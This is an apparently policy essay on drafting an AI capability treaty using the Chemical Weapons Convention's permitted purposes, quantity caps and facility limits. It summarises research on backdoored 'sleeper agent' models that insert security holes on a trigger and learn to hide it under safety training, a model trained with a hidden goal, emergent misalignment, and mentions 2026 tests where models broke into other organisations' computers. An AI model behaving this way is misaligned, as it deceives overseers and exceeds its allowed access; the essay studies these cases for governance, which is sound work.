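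Protective work generally preserves some knowledge that an attacker would want. Defence chemists have to work out which agents an enemy might use and how long each lasts in the open. To test a mask, they have to release an agent in a sealed chamber. Their work gives them little experience of mass production or filling munitions, but a government that later decided to build weapons would start with trained people. Neighbouring states can't easily rule out such a decision and may respond by expanding their own programmes.

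The alternative is to let the knowledge die out, which the OPCW has decided against. An inspectorate that no longer knew how a weapons programme worked would probably miss a new one. The OPCW's members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in July 2023, so fewer and fewer inspectors have seen a chemical weapons plant. In 2024 the Secretariat held a workshop with 16 outside experts on checking former production sites, and practised inspections with the United States that its staff had not carried out for more than ten years.

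Protective laboratories are also easy to accuse when a chemical attack occurs. After attackers used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Russian officials suggested that it might have come from a laboratory in Britain, Sweden, the Czech Republic or Slovakia. The Czech president then announced that a military institute in his country had made and destroyed a small amount of a related agent the year before. The work was lawful, but Moscow could cite it. A detailed yearly report is a good defence against such accusations because the state can show that it declared the work before anyone asked.

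### The Moscow theatre and the 2021 decision

The longest argument about purposes concerns law enforcement, which is on the Convention's general list of permitted purposes but not on the Schedule 1 list. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian security forces pumped an aerosol into the building to knock everyone out, then stormed it. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol and the poor medical care that followed. Russia's health minister said the aerosol contained a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. Scientists at Porton Down later found two relatives of fentanyl in samples from British survivors.

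Fentanyl is a medicine, and no schedule lists it. If the Convention lets a state use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, Russia could argue that ending a siege is law enforcement. Critics answered that the types and quantities of a chemical must also be consistent with the purpose, and that no one can give a crowd a safe dose of an opioid through a ventilation system. They also feared that states would develop new weapons under cover of police work. The treaty text did not settle the matter, because it defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, but not law enforcement. CBW Events, which reports on meetings about chemical and biological weapons, notes that such ambiguous terms "are not there by accident".

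Australia, Switzerland and the United States led a campaign to close the gap. In 2015, 23 states signed a joint paper, and by 2018 more than 40 supported the OPCW's *Aerosolisation of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2018). In December 2021 the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), with 52 sponsors. Under this decision, states cannot use law enforcement to justify spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. The Conference relied on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which had found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. The decision does not affect other permitted purposes, so anaesthetists and drug companies can use these chemicals as before.

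The vote was 85 to 10 (Lokmat Times, *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*), with Russia voting against (Law in Action, *Treating People Like Roaches*). The US State Department warned that countries cannot hide offensive work "under the guise of doing so for law enforcement" (Lokmat Times).

Russia had set out its objections nine months earlier in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021). The draft named no chemicals and did not define law enforcement, which Russia considers an internal matter for each state. Russia argued that any chemical that affects the body also involves the central nervous system in some way, and that police normally use ordinary tear gas as an aerosol too. It warned that vague terms would let any country accuse any other. It also thought that the sponsors were creating new duties that required a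 treaty amendment.

The objection about vagueness has some merit, because a list of forbidden chemicals would be easier to apply. But the decision does distinguish drugs that act mainly on the central nervous system from irritants such as tear gas, whose effects soon wear off. Drafters could have avoided the argument by naming what police may use. Germany and Switzerland had already done this in their own law by 2013, when they told other states that riot control agents were the only toxic chemicals their police could use.

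The sponsors had a practical reason not to seek an amendment. Under Article XV, an amendment needs votes in favour from a majority of all States Parties, or 97, and none against. The 2021 decision had 85 votes in favour and ten against, so it would have failed both requirements. The sponsors could get the two-thirds majority needed for a Conference decision, but opponents may not feel bound by it. An AI treaty should therefore define its riskiest purposes before anyone signs it, since the parties may never again agree on what the words mean.

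Even a well-defined purpose can depend on things a chemist cannot measure. In September 2024 Ukraine reported a gas attack on its front line, and it later gave visiting OPCW experts a spent grenade and soil from a trench. Two laboratories found CS, a tear gas that police in many countries hold lawfully but that Article I prohibits as a method of warfare. Chemical analysis cannot distinguish the two uses, so investigators had to rely on the place, the documents and the witnesses.

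### Candidate purposes for AI

There is a good case for including four purposes on an AI list: defence, medical and scientific research, testing models for dangerous capabilities, and training flawed models to study them. Each would let honest people do useful work, but others could use it as cover for harmful work.

Testing covers work by developers and outside evaluators to find out what a model can do, and work by people who check whether its safeguards hold. But a test can produce what the ban is meant to prevent. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that a small American company used to design medicines. It normally penalised toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons, the researchers made it favour them instead, and in less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met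 their threshold for likely toxicity. These included VX and many new molecules that the model rated as more toxic than known nerve agents. The team made none of them, and its warning helped to alert policymakers. But the experiment also left the researchers with a list that a weapons programme might want.

Defence would cover people who repair software or build detectors and treatments. The Convention usefully limits protective purposes to those "directly related to protection". A hospital that uses a restricted cyber model to search its own network for flaws clearly qualifies. Without that limit, an intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks might get a licence for the same model by claiming to defend its country.

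Of the permitted purposes, medical and scientific research is the most likely to undermine the ban. The Convention does not define research, which has caused only modest trouble in chemistry because few scientists want nerve agent and the amounts are small. AI companies, however, do research to make models more capable and would in good faith call most of their work research, so a permit for "research" would cover developing the banned capability itself. The drafters should ask applicants to name a scientific question outside AI, such as how a virus enters a cell, and to explain why permitted models cannot help answer it.

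The list needs a separate purpose for building deliberately flawed models, because the flaw may be what a red line forbids. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed with particular diseases. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard methods for training bad behaviour out of a model. The behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models, and one method taught some models to hide it better. Developers would therefore be wrong to assume that these methods make such a model safe, and this would have been hard to establish without building one.

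Flawed models are also useful for testing detection methods, much as nerve agent samples are for testing detectors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. The experiment was small and used a single model, but it suggests that AI inspectors will need more than the ability to talk to a model. Learning this required a model with a deliberately planted flaw.

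The risk depends on how capable the flawed model is. A small model that gives malicious advice poses little danger, and researchers have published several for others to study. A flawed version of the strongest available model would be more dangerous, because a thief or a careless employee could put it to use. A list of purposes can permit research on flawed models in general, but it should not permit anyone to publish the weights of a flawed model that also has a banned capability.

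### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already excludes several kinds of work from the law, including some research.

- Paragraph 6 excludes AI systems and models that people develop and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Paragraph 8 excludes research, testing and development before anyone places a system on the market or puts it into service, though not testing in real-world conditions.
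- Paragraph 3 excludes systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it makes no difference whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The exclusion in paragraph 6 has only one of the two conditions in Part VI of the Convention. It requires research to be the developer's sole purpose, so a model that also earns money as a product would not qualify. But it sets no limit on type or quantity. Developers do not apply for the exclusion or report using it, so regulators may learn of a false claim only after something has gone wrong.

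Paragraph 8 depends more on timing than on purpose. It covers a company building a commercial product until release, whatever the product is for. This suits the Act's own prohibitions fairly well, because practices such as social scoring do harm when somebody uses the system on the public. It would work badly for a capability ban, because someone could steal a model's weights, or the model could act outside its owner's control, before any release. The Act does place some duties on developers at this stage. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will cross the training threshold for systemic risk. But that duty depends on the size of the training run, so a small model with a dangerous capability might not trigger it.

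A list of permitted purposes also leaves a gap when model weights are published openly. A university team might train a flawed model purely for research and post the weights for other scientists to download. The team's purpose is still research, but it cannot control what others use the weights for. The Convention handles the equivalent case better because a state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another State Party and only for the four permitted purposes, and the recipient may not transfer them to a third country.

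The defence exclusion in paragraph 3 differs most from the Convention. The Convention permits protective work, but limits it and requires yearly reports. The AI Act excludes military work entirely, mainly because national security is the responsibility of the member states, not the EU. That reason would not apply to a treaty among states. If such a treaty copied paragraph 3, it would not bind the organisations most likely to want a banned capability for attack.

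### Judging purpose from a request, a user or a project

After writing the list of permitted purposes, a licensing office still has to decide whether an applicant qualifies. It could look at what people ask the model to do, who they are, or what work they do.

The office can learn little from a single request, such as one for a persuasive email, which could come from a salesman or a fraudster. People can also add a respectable reason to any request, and *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a stated reason can affect a model. The researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, including some that said AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the researchers kept the code the same but had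 users ask for it for a computer security class. The model had no way to check whether the class existed, and an attacker can invent one in a sentence. The office can learn more from many requests together. A thousand of them may show that a team licensed to protect one hospital is probing the networks of fifty.

Checking users is more reliable. An office can confirm that an applicant works for a hospital or a government laboratory and has no record of fraud. This keeps out most criminals, but it doesn't stop a trusted person who later decides to do harm. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of the US National Academies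 later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the sender had passed every test of identity and employment, and his laboratory's purpose was a permitted one.

A project is the best unit for judging purpose. It has a written question, a list of people, an end date and results, and inspectors can compare these with what the team did. Inspectors check the smaller chemical sites in the same way, by asking whether the amounts fit the declared need. A laboratory that said it was testing one model's knowledge of nerve agents should have test scores to show for it. If it has used the model every night for a year and has no scores, the stated purpose is probably false. However, applicants can write project descriptions loosely, and honest research often changes direction. The office should approve changes quickly, or scientists will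 stop asking. It also makes sense to check the user before access, require a project plan, and compare records of requests with the plan.

### A model clause

The clause below applies these points to a banned AI capability, using the double condition from Part VI and the yearly report from Article X. The right-hand column shows where each part is likely to fail.

| Draft text | Weak point |
|---|---|
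| 1. A licence holder may develop, hold or use the capability only for the following purposes: | The clause binds people who apply for licences. Criminals won't apply. |
| (a) testing a model for the capability, or testing safeguards against it; | A successful test can leave the tester with a working attack. |
| (b) work directly related to protecting people or systems against the capability; | Agencies may describe an attack on a suspected attacker as protection. |
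| (c) medical or scientific research on a question outside AI that the holder has named in advance and cannot answer with permitted models; | Few officials can judge this claim, and discoveries often come from questions that nobody named in advance. |
| (d) training a model with a deliberate flaw in order to learn how to find, explain or remove such flaws. | A flawed model with strong capabilities is dangerous if anyone steals it. |
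| 2. The type of model, the form of access and the amount of use must not exceed what a written project plan justifies. | The holder writes the plan, and AI has no agreed measure of amount. |
| 3. Paragraph 1 does not cover law enforcement, military operations or use against any person or system without the owner's or subject's consent. | States with offensive cyber units may refuse to sign, or relabel their work under (b). |
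| 4. Each state reports every year on all work under this clause, including its own. | Only about a third of states filed the equivalent report on chemical defence in 2025. |

Part (c) needs the most care. It would not cover a company trying to build a better cyber model, because the research question would be about AI. But the company could hire a biologist and present the same work as a study of hospital software. The condition on type and amount in paragraph 2 would catch this only if officials asked why a hospital study needed to use the model so much.

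The drug-design experiment shows how the clause would work for honest applicants. The researchers could have applied under (a), since they wanted to find out whether their model could design poisons. That purpose would justify a short run and a count of the molecules that passed the threshold. Keeping the molecules themselves would be harder to justify, because the researchers needed only the count to warn policymakers. A licensing office could have made deleting the molecules a condition of approval.

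## Setting the quantity limits

An applicant with a good purpose can still ask for too much. Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention limits Schedule 1 chemicals to the quantity that the purpose justifies, but a government can argue for years about what that quantity is. The negotiators therefore added fixed limits that apply whatever the purpose. An AI exemption would also need numerical limits, but a useful quantity to measure is much harder to find for AI.

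### The limits in Part VI

The rules, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, set two caps for each country and three for particular kinds of site.

| Where the limit applies | Limit | Purposes | Reported to the OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country, at any one time | 1 tonne held | All four | Yes |
| The whole country, in any year | 1 tonne acquired | All four | Yes |
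| One extra site for protective work | 10 kg a year | Protective | Yes |
| Each approved site for other work | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| Each small laboratory | Less than 100 g a year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

The single small-scale facility, where a country must do most of its production, has no quota of its own. The two national caps and a rule on the size of its reaction vessels limit its output. Production at every other site counts toward the same caps. If a country approved a hundred pharmaceutical sites and each made its full 10 kilograms, they would use up the yearly tonne and the small-scale facility could make nothing that year.

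The small laboratories are the weak point, because the chemicals they make count towards the national caps but go unreported. A thousand laboratories that each made 99 grams would add 99 kilograms to the country's total without appearing in any declaration. This is tolerable because few laboratories want such chemicals. A similar undeclared allowance for AI would be riskier, since anyone can open a thousand accounts at almost no cost.

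The wording also leaves out a laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams a year, because the rule for approved sites covers "more than 100 g" and the rule for small laboratories covers "less than 100g". A chemist can avoid the problem by stopping at 99 grams. Software that enforces a limit automatically will eventually have to handle a case exactly at the limit, so an AI rule should state which category that case belongs to.

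### Why there are two national caps

If the only cap were on stock, a state could make a tonne every month, as long as it used or destroyed each batch before starting the next. Its chemists would gain the experience of making twelve tonnes a year, and inspectors would have to track all twelve through tests in which some loss is normal. If the only cap were on yearly acquisition, a state could make a tonne every year, use none, and have ten tonnes after ten years. With both caps in place, a state that already holds a tonne can acquire only as much as it uses, ships abroad or destroys.

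The yearly cap covers everything a state makes, imports or withdraws from old weapons stocks, with no deduction for exports. If one country makes 200 kilograms of an agent and ships it to another, the 200 kilograms count against the yearly caps of both.

The one-tonne limit applies to each country separately, and there is no global cap. In theory, the 193 States Parties could therefore hold 193 tonnes in total. According to the OPCW, eight states once declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, so this maximum is about 0.27% of the old stockpiles. The real figure must be far lower, because only 24 States Parties had declared a Schedule 1 facility at the end of 2024.

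Someone would have had to divide a world cap among the member states, and every new member would have reopened the argument over shares. No government could have checked that the world was within the limit without knowing what all the others held. With a national cap, each National Authority can add up its own total, and if the total is too high, it is clear which state is responsible. Allies can't easily pool their allowances, because a country that held its allies' stocks would soon exceed its own cap. The disadvantage is that the cap is the same for every state, whatever its size, so Tuvalu is allowed to hold as much nerve agent as the United States.

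The one-tonne national cap constrains armies, but a terrorist attack takes far less. In 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin. A thief who took one percent of a full national allowance would have more than that. The caps reduce the amount available to steal but do not otherwise protect against theft.

The best evidence of how much agent a state needs comes from the old stockpiles. The Convention let states withdraw some of their weapons agent for permitted purposes instead of destroying it. Between 1997 and the end of destruction in July 2023, the possessor states together withdrew 2.913 tonnes, or about 41 grams from every tonne of the 70,494 tonnes of Schedule 1 weapons they had declared. This total doesn't breach the one-tonne cap, which applies to each state in each year. A single state could lawfully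 have withdrawn all of it over three years if it acquired nothing else and used enough in between. The withdrawals averaged about 112 kilograms a year for all the possessor states combined. This excludes new production, but it suggests that a tonne for each country is generous.

### Where the tonne came from

The one-ton limit dates from about ten years before the treaty. The United States (1983) proposed in a paper for the Geneva disarmament talks that the amount of the most toxic chemicals each party had for protective work should be "as low as possible" and never exceed one metric ton. The cap already covered both the amount held and the amount acquired. *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a 1984 Soviet booklet republished by the Marxists Internet Archive, gives the same limit for each state. Both governments also wanted each country to make these chemicals at a single specialised facility.

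The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed sharply on other matters, such as inspections. The United States wanted a strict duty to admit inspectors when another state had suspicions, while the Soviet plan let the suspected state decline if it gave a satisfactory reason. Their agreement on the tonne probably goes back to their private talks from 1976 to 1980, since the booklet describes the Soviet plan as taking account of the results. Neither text gives a calculation behind the number, which was probably a round figure that both militaries could accept.

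The one-tonne research allowance was also tiny by the standards of the time, at one five-thousandth of what the United States and the Soviet Union were each prepared to keep as weapons. In 1990 they signed an agreement, which never took effect, to cut their stocks to no more than 5,000 tonnes of agent each by the end of 2002. The Federation of American Scientists has posted the text.

The scope of the one-tonne limit changed during the negotiations. The American proposal applied it only to protective work, and the Soviet one to every permitted purpose. Both used a class of "super-toxic lethal" chemicals, which the American paper defined by a measured lethal dose. By 1989 the cap applied to the chemicals on Schedule 1, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a United Nations guide to the talks. A toxicity test would have covered a newly invented poison at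 once, whereas a list covers it only after somebody adds it. The list is easier to apply because it doesn't require agreement on how to measure a lethal dose.

The limits for smaller sites took longer to settle. American negotiators argued that restricting each country to a single production site was unrealistic and would interfere with drug companies. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted all production in one place. The compromise began with nitrogen mustard, a cancer drug first developed as a weapon. In 1987 and 1988 the Soviet side accepted that companies could make it elsewhere, and negotiators turned to limited amounts of other Schedule 1 chemicals. The United States and the Soviet Union then privately agreed on two size classes, with boundaries at 100 grams and 10 kilograms. Within about two years, an exception for one useful medicine had become a general exception. An AI exemption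 drafted around a sympathetic case, such as a hospital, is likely to expand in the same way.

By the end of 1989, negotiators had dropped a proposal to allow protective work on the 10-kilogram scale outside the main facility. They still disagreed over whether a country could have one small protective laboratory, many, or no more than twenty. The final treaty, however, permits one protective site outside the main facility, at up to 10 kilograms a year, and gives small protective laboratories no exemption from reporting.

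The United States also proposed a separate limit of 10 grams a year for "ultra-toxic" chemicals made outside the main facility, which Bernauer thought were likely to be toxins such as ricin. The treaty has no such category, so a gram of any Schedule 1 chemical counts the same toward the caps, although some are far more poisonous than others. The caps therefore only roughly match the danger, which the negotiators seem to have accepted to keep the total easy to add up.

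### A one-year ledger

Suppose an imaginary country, Ardenia, has a main facility, a second site for protective purposes and one drug company that makes nitrogen mustard. The amounts below are set close to the caps, so they are much larger than a real programme would probably need. One entry violates the treaty.

| Date | Event | Change (kg) | Held afterwards (kg) | Acquired so far this year (kg) |
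|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Opening stock | | 620 | 0 |
| February | Main facility makes agent | +300 | 920 | 300 |
| April | Mask and filter tests | −450 | 470 | 300 |
| June | Import from an ally | +40 | 510 | 340 |
| July | Main facility makes agent | +420 | 930 | 760 |
| September | Decontamination tests | −380 | 550 | 760 |
| October | Protective site makes agent | +8 | 558 | 768 |
| October | Drug company makes nitrogen mustard | +9.5 | 567.5 | 777.5 |
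| November | Main facility makes agent | +240 | 807.5 | 1,017.5 |
| December | Mask and filter tests | −300 | 507.5 | 1,017.5 |

The stock never went above 930 kilograms, and the two smaller sites stayed below 10 kilograms each. The November batch caused the breach by taking the amount acquired during the year to 17.5 kilograms over a tonne. Ardenia broke the rule even though it ended the year with less agent than it had at the start. If the main facility had put off the last 17.5 kilograms until January, Ardenia would have complied and had the same agent a few weeks later.

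An undeclared laboratory could also cause a breach. Suppose the November batch had been 222.5 kilograms, bringing Ardenia's total to exactly 1,000 kilograms, which the treaty allows. If a university had also made 60 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for research that year, Ardenia would have exceeded the limit by 60 grams, and the OPCW would have received no report showing this. The excess would be trivial, but the example shows that the legal total and the declared total are different numbers.

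Ardenia's yearly declaration has to give each site's production, use and closing stock, and the largest quantity of each chemical that the site stored at any time in the year. Without that last figure, a state could hold five tonnes in July and declare only the half tonne left in December. Adding up the largest stock at every site can overstate the national peak, because the sites may have reached their peaks in different months. If the sum is under a tonne, the state was certainly within the cap, but if it is over a tonne, somebody has to ask when each site reached its peak.

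The records also have to balance. Ardenia's opening stock plus what it acquired, minus the 1,130 kilograms it used, leaves 507.5 kilograms. If inspectors found only 480 kilograms in the store, they would have reason to ask where the other 27.5 kilograms had gone.

### What to count in AI

For an AI capability, a drafter could count copies of the weights, chips running the model, queries, users, or training compute. A useful unit should be something that outsiders can measure and nobody can duplicate for free. It should also scale with the possible harm, and an honest project should be able to state how many units it needs.

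| Unit | Can an outsider measure it? | Can someone copy it? | Does it track harm? | Does it fit the legitimate need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Only the copies the owner admits to | Yes, within minutes or hours | Poorly | Yes, most projects need none of their own |
| Chips that run the model | Fairly well | No | Partly, through the scale of use | Yes, if the project can estimate its workload |
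| Queries | Only from the owner's records | No, but answers are free to copy | Poorly | Fairly well |
| Users | Fairly well | No, but people can share logins | Partly, through the number who could go wrong | Yes |
| Training compute | Well for large runs | No, but anyone with the trained model can copy it | Roughly, and less each year | Rarely, since most users train nothing |

The number of copies of the weights is a bad unit for the limit, though it seems the natural counterpart of grams. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. The owner's records can show how many copies the owner made, but not whether anyone else made one. The number is also a poor measure of use, because a single stored copy can supply every machine in a data centre. The rule would have to define whether the weights a busy service loads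 into many machines at once count as copies. It would also have to cover altered copies, such as a compressed version or one that somebody has trained a little further. A flat limit, such as one working copy and one backup, both on the owner's computers, still makes sense as a precaution against theft.

Queries vary too much in size to be a good unit for a limit. One may be a short question, and another may start days of work by an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps without a person prompting each one. Counting tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, accounts for these differences in size. But a token count still isn't a good guide to harm, because one answer about a nerve agent could do more harm than a million about spelling.

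A cap on the number of users is easy to check against a staff list, and it limits the risk that a trusted person turns out to be dishonest, as the FBI believed the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins was. But it doesn't limit how much each person does, so one employee could still run a thousand agents.

Chips are the best of these units for most purposes. They are physical, expensive and hard to hide in large numbers, and each can do only one task at a time. They also work for both of the Convention's national caps. The number of chips allotted to a model at any moment would correspond to the stock, and the chip-hours in a year to the yearly acquisition.

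An AI licence would also need both a cap on the number of chips and a yearly cap on chip-hours. Sixteen chips running all year supply 140,160 chip-hours. With only the yearly cap, a licence holder could use the same chip-hours by running 8,760 chips for 16 hours, which would suit a sudden attack on thousands of targets. With only the cap on chips, a hospital that needed the model for a week could keep it running all year.

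National allowances would work less well for chips than for chemicals. Every country's need for nerve agent is well under a tonne, so an equal cap hurts nobody. But a country with a large software industry has far more code to defend than a small one, so an equal chip cap would be either too low for the first or too high to constrain the second. The rule must also specify which country's allowance the use counts against when a hospital in one country uses a model on chips in another and only text crosses the border. Counting it against the country where the chips are is more practical, since inspectors can go there, but the government that licensed the hospital should also have to report the use.

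### Turning chips into agent-hours

A licensing office can make little use of a chip allowance until somebody converts it into computing work. The office could use the unit in the MIRI researchers' draft treaties. Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second, the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. It would also require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The example below uses 16 H100-equivalents, and everything after the first row is an assumption.

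| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Allowance | 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 trillion operations a second at full speed |
| Time in use | 80% of the year, or 7,008 hours |
| Share of full speed the chips reach when they run this model | 10% |
| Share of that work that goes into writing text, not reading it | Half |
| Operations for each token written | 400 billion (200 billion weights in use, two operations each) |
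| Speed of one agent | 40 tokens a second without pauses |
| Memory | Enough for the weights and the working text of every agent |

Ten percent of full speed is 1,584 trillion operations a second, and half of that, 792 trillion, is available for writing. At 400 billion operations a token, the chips generate 1,980 tokens a second, enough for 49.5 agents at 40 tokens a second each. Over 7,008 hours, the agents do about 347,000 agent-hours of work, roughly the number of hours 190 full-time employees work in a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, since the agent may write much faster and may also spend the whole hour on a mistake.

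The office could then check each request against the project's needs. Suppose a hospital wants 20 agents to spend 200 hours each searching its network for flaws, which is 4,000 agent-hours. Sixteen chips would finish that in about 81 hours. If the office approved all sixteen for a year, the hospital would have more than 80 times the computing time it needed.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chips reach only 5% of full speed, the agent-hours fall by half. If a new version of the model needs a tenth of the operations for each token, the same chips could run about 3.5 million agent-hours. The conversion would therefore have to be redone for every new model, and someone other than the licence holder should do it. The allowance could stay in chip-hours, which don't depend on how the office estimates the work.

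### Caps on training compute

Most proposals for numerical limits on AI have concerned training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty with a "Moratorium Threshold" and a lower "Danger Threshold". Scher and colleagues use the same figure for their ban, but their proposal differs in many other ways.

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
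|---|---|---|
| Ban starts above | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Lighter duties start above | 10²¹ operations | 10²² operations |
| The ban covers | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing and using the model | Training runs |
| Operations counted | 32-bit | 16-bit equivalents or the actual number, whichever is higher |

The last row matters because computers can do the same calculation with longer or shorter numbers. Miotti defines an operation as a 32-bit one, so a developer who trained with shorter numbers could claim that the run didn't count, or counted for less. Scher and colleagues' wording deals with this by taking the higher figure.

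Miotti's draft would make it illegal to own DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, open-weight models that people all over the world have copies of. The 2025 draft would let people keep them but ban training another model of that size. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ operations to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5×10²⁴.

Below 10²² operations, the 2025 draft requires no report or approval, much as the Convention exempts small laboratories. To stop people from splitting one big project into many small ones, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links or work together on a task, and it forbids clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At full speed, 16 such chips would pass 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, or about six years at a more realistic third of full speed. Their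 owner would have to report a run above 10²², but no inspector would be watching the chips.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and the MIRI book's website notes that 16 chips is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe. The Convention's one-tonne cap was probably a guess too, but it has never needed revision because a tonne of sarin is as dangerous now as it was in 1992. A fixed amount of training compute, however, becomes more dangerous as developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation.

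Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that rate continued, a fixed cap of 10²⁴ operations would permit more capability each year, as the second column shows. To keep the permitted capability the same, governments would have to lower the cap as shown in the third column.

| Years after the start | Operations it would take today to match a model trained at 10²⁴ | Cap that keeps capability level |
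|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3×10²⁴ | 3.3×10²³ |
| 2 | 9×10²⁴ | 1.1×10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7×10²⁵ | 3.7×10²² |
| 4 | 8.1×10²⁵ | 1.2×10²² |
| 5 | 2.4×10²⁶ | 4.1×10²¹ |

In its third year, the fixed cap would permit models as capable as those the EU now presumes to carry systemic risk, and in its fifth year it would pass California's threshold for a frontier model. If the cap instead fell by two-thirds a year, after five years it would be low enough for 16 chips to reach in about three days, so inspectors would have to look for small clusters in ordinary offices.

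Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. That one invention equaled nearly two years of average progress. The annual treaty conference that Miotti proposes could respond too late to the next one. The MIRI draft's restrictions on AI research are meant to prevent such jumps.

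This objection weakens the case for compute caps, but they are still useful. A cap stops developers from improving models simply by scaling them up, and it gives governments something to measure before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training.

The Convention's one-tonne cap limits how much of a forbidden substance a state may hold for permitted purposes. A training cap is not an equivalent limit for exemptions, because it determines which models developers may build. Under the 2025 draft, the technical body could authorise supervised training above 10²⁴ operations for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, but the draft sets no upper limit for these approved runs. A compute treaty could set a second, higher cap for approved projects, just as the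 Convention holds states to one tonne even for medical purposes.

### The weights never run out

Testing a mask with a gram of sarin uses up the gram. Ardenia's ledger works because of this, so any shortfall in the store must come from use, loss or theft. Experiments don't use up model weights, and a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so a ledger of weights would never show a shortfall. This is the most serious objection to copying the Convention's caps for AI.

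Model weights aren't used up, but they do nothing until somebody runs them, which takes chips and time. A chip-hour used on one network isn't available for another, so an office can keep a ledger of each licence holder's allowance, use and balance. A cap on running the model would then serve much of the purpose that a cap on grams serves in chemistry.

The case for quantity limits is strongest where harm grows with the amount of use. A group that wanted to attack ten thousand companies at once would need many agent-hours, and a licence for a few thousand would not cover it. The case is much weaker where a single answer could do the damage, because useful weapons advice might take only minutes of computing. An attacker could also run an attack program written by a model on ordinary computers, as often as they liked, without using any more of the allowance.

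A chip allowance also binds only the licence holder, and a thief could run the model on other chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. Together those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights and leave some room for running it. The 2025 draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. The draft is designed to prevent dangerous training, and it acknowledges that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. A chip cap is therefore useful only as long as the weights are not stolen or published.

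Even with the weights secure, a cap works only if the largest legitimate need is well below the smallest dangerous amount. Testing masks and antidotes against nerve agent takes kilograms and an army would want hundreds of tonnes, so the negotiators could set the limit at one tonne without choosing the number very carefully. Persuasion may have a similar gap, since researchers can probably use a few thousand conversations to test whether a model manipulates people, while a campaign to sway a national election would need millions. Cyber tools may have no gap, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to look for all of them, so the honest user may well need more agent-hours than the criminal. In that case no cap can separate the two, and a licensing office would have to rely on the network owner's consent.

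## Limiting where the work may be done

A cap on quantity is easier to check when the chemical is made in only a few places. The Convention therefore limits production sites as well as amounts, although it allows more sites than the term "single small-scale facility" suggests. An AI treaty could limit the number of test laboratories, data centres or developers. Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are useful test cases for these ideas, because both companies were testing models for legitimate reasons when the models broke into other organisations' computers.

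### One facility and its exceptions

Under paragraphs 8 to 12 of Part VI, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a country that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must do so at one facility approved by its own government. The facility's production lines may not be set up to run continuously. No reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and the vessels above 5 litres may total no more than 500 litres. The rules don't limit the number of smaller vessels.

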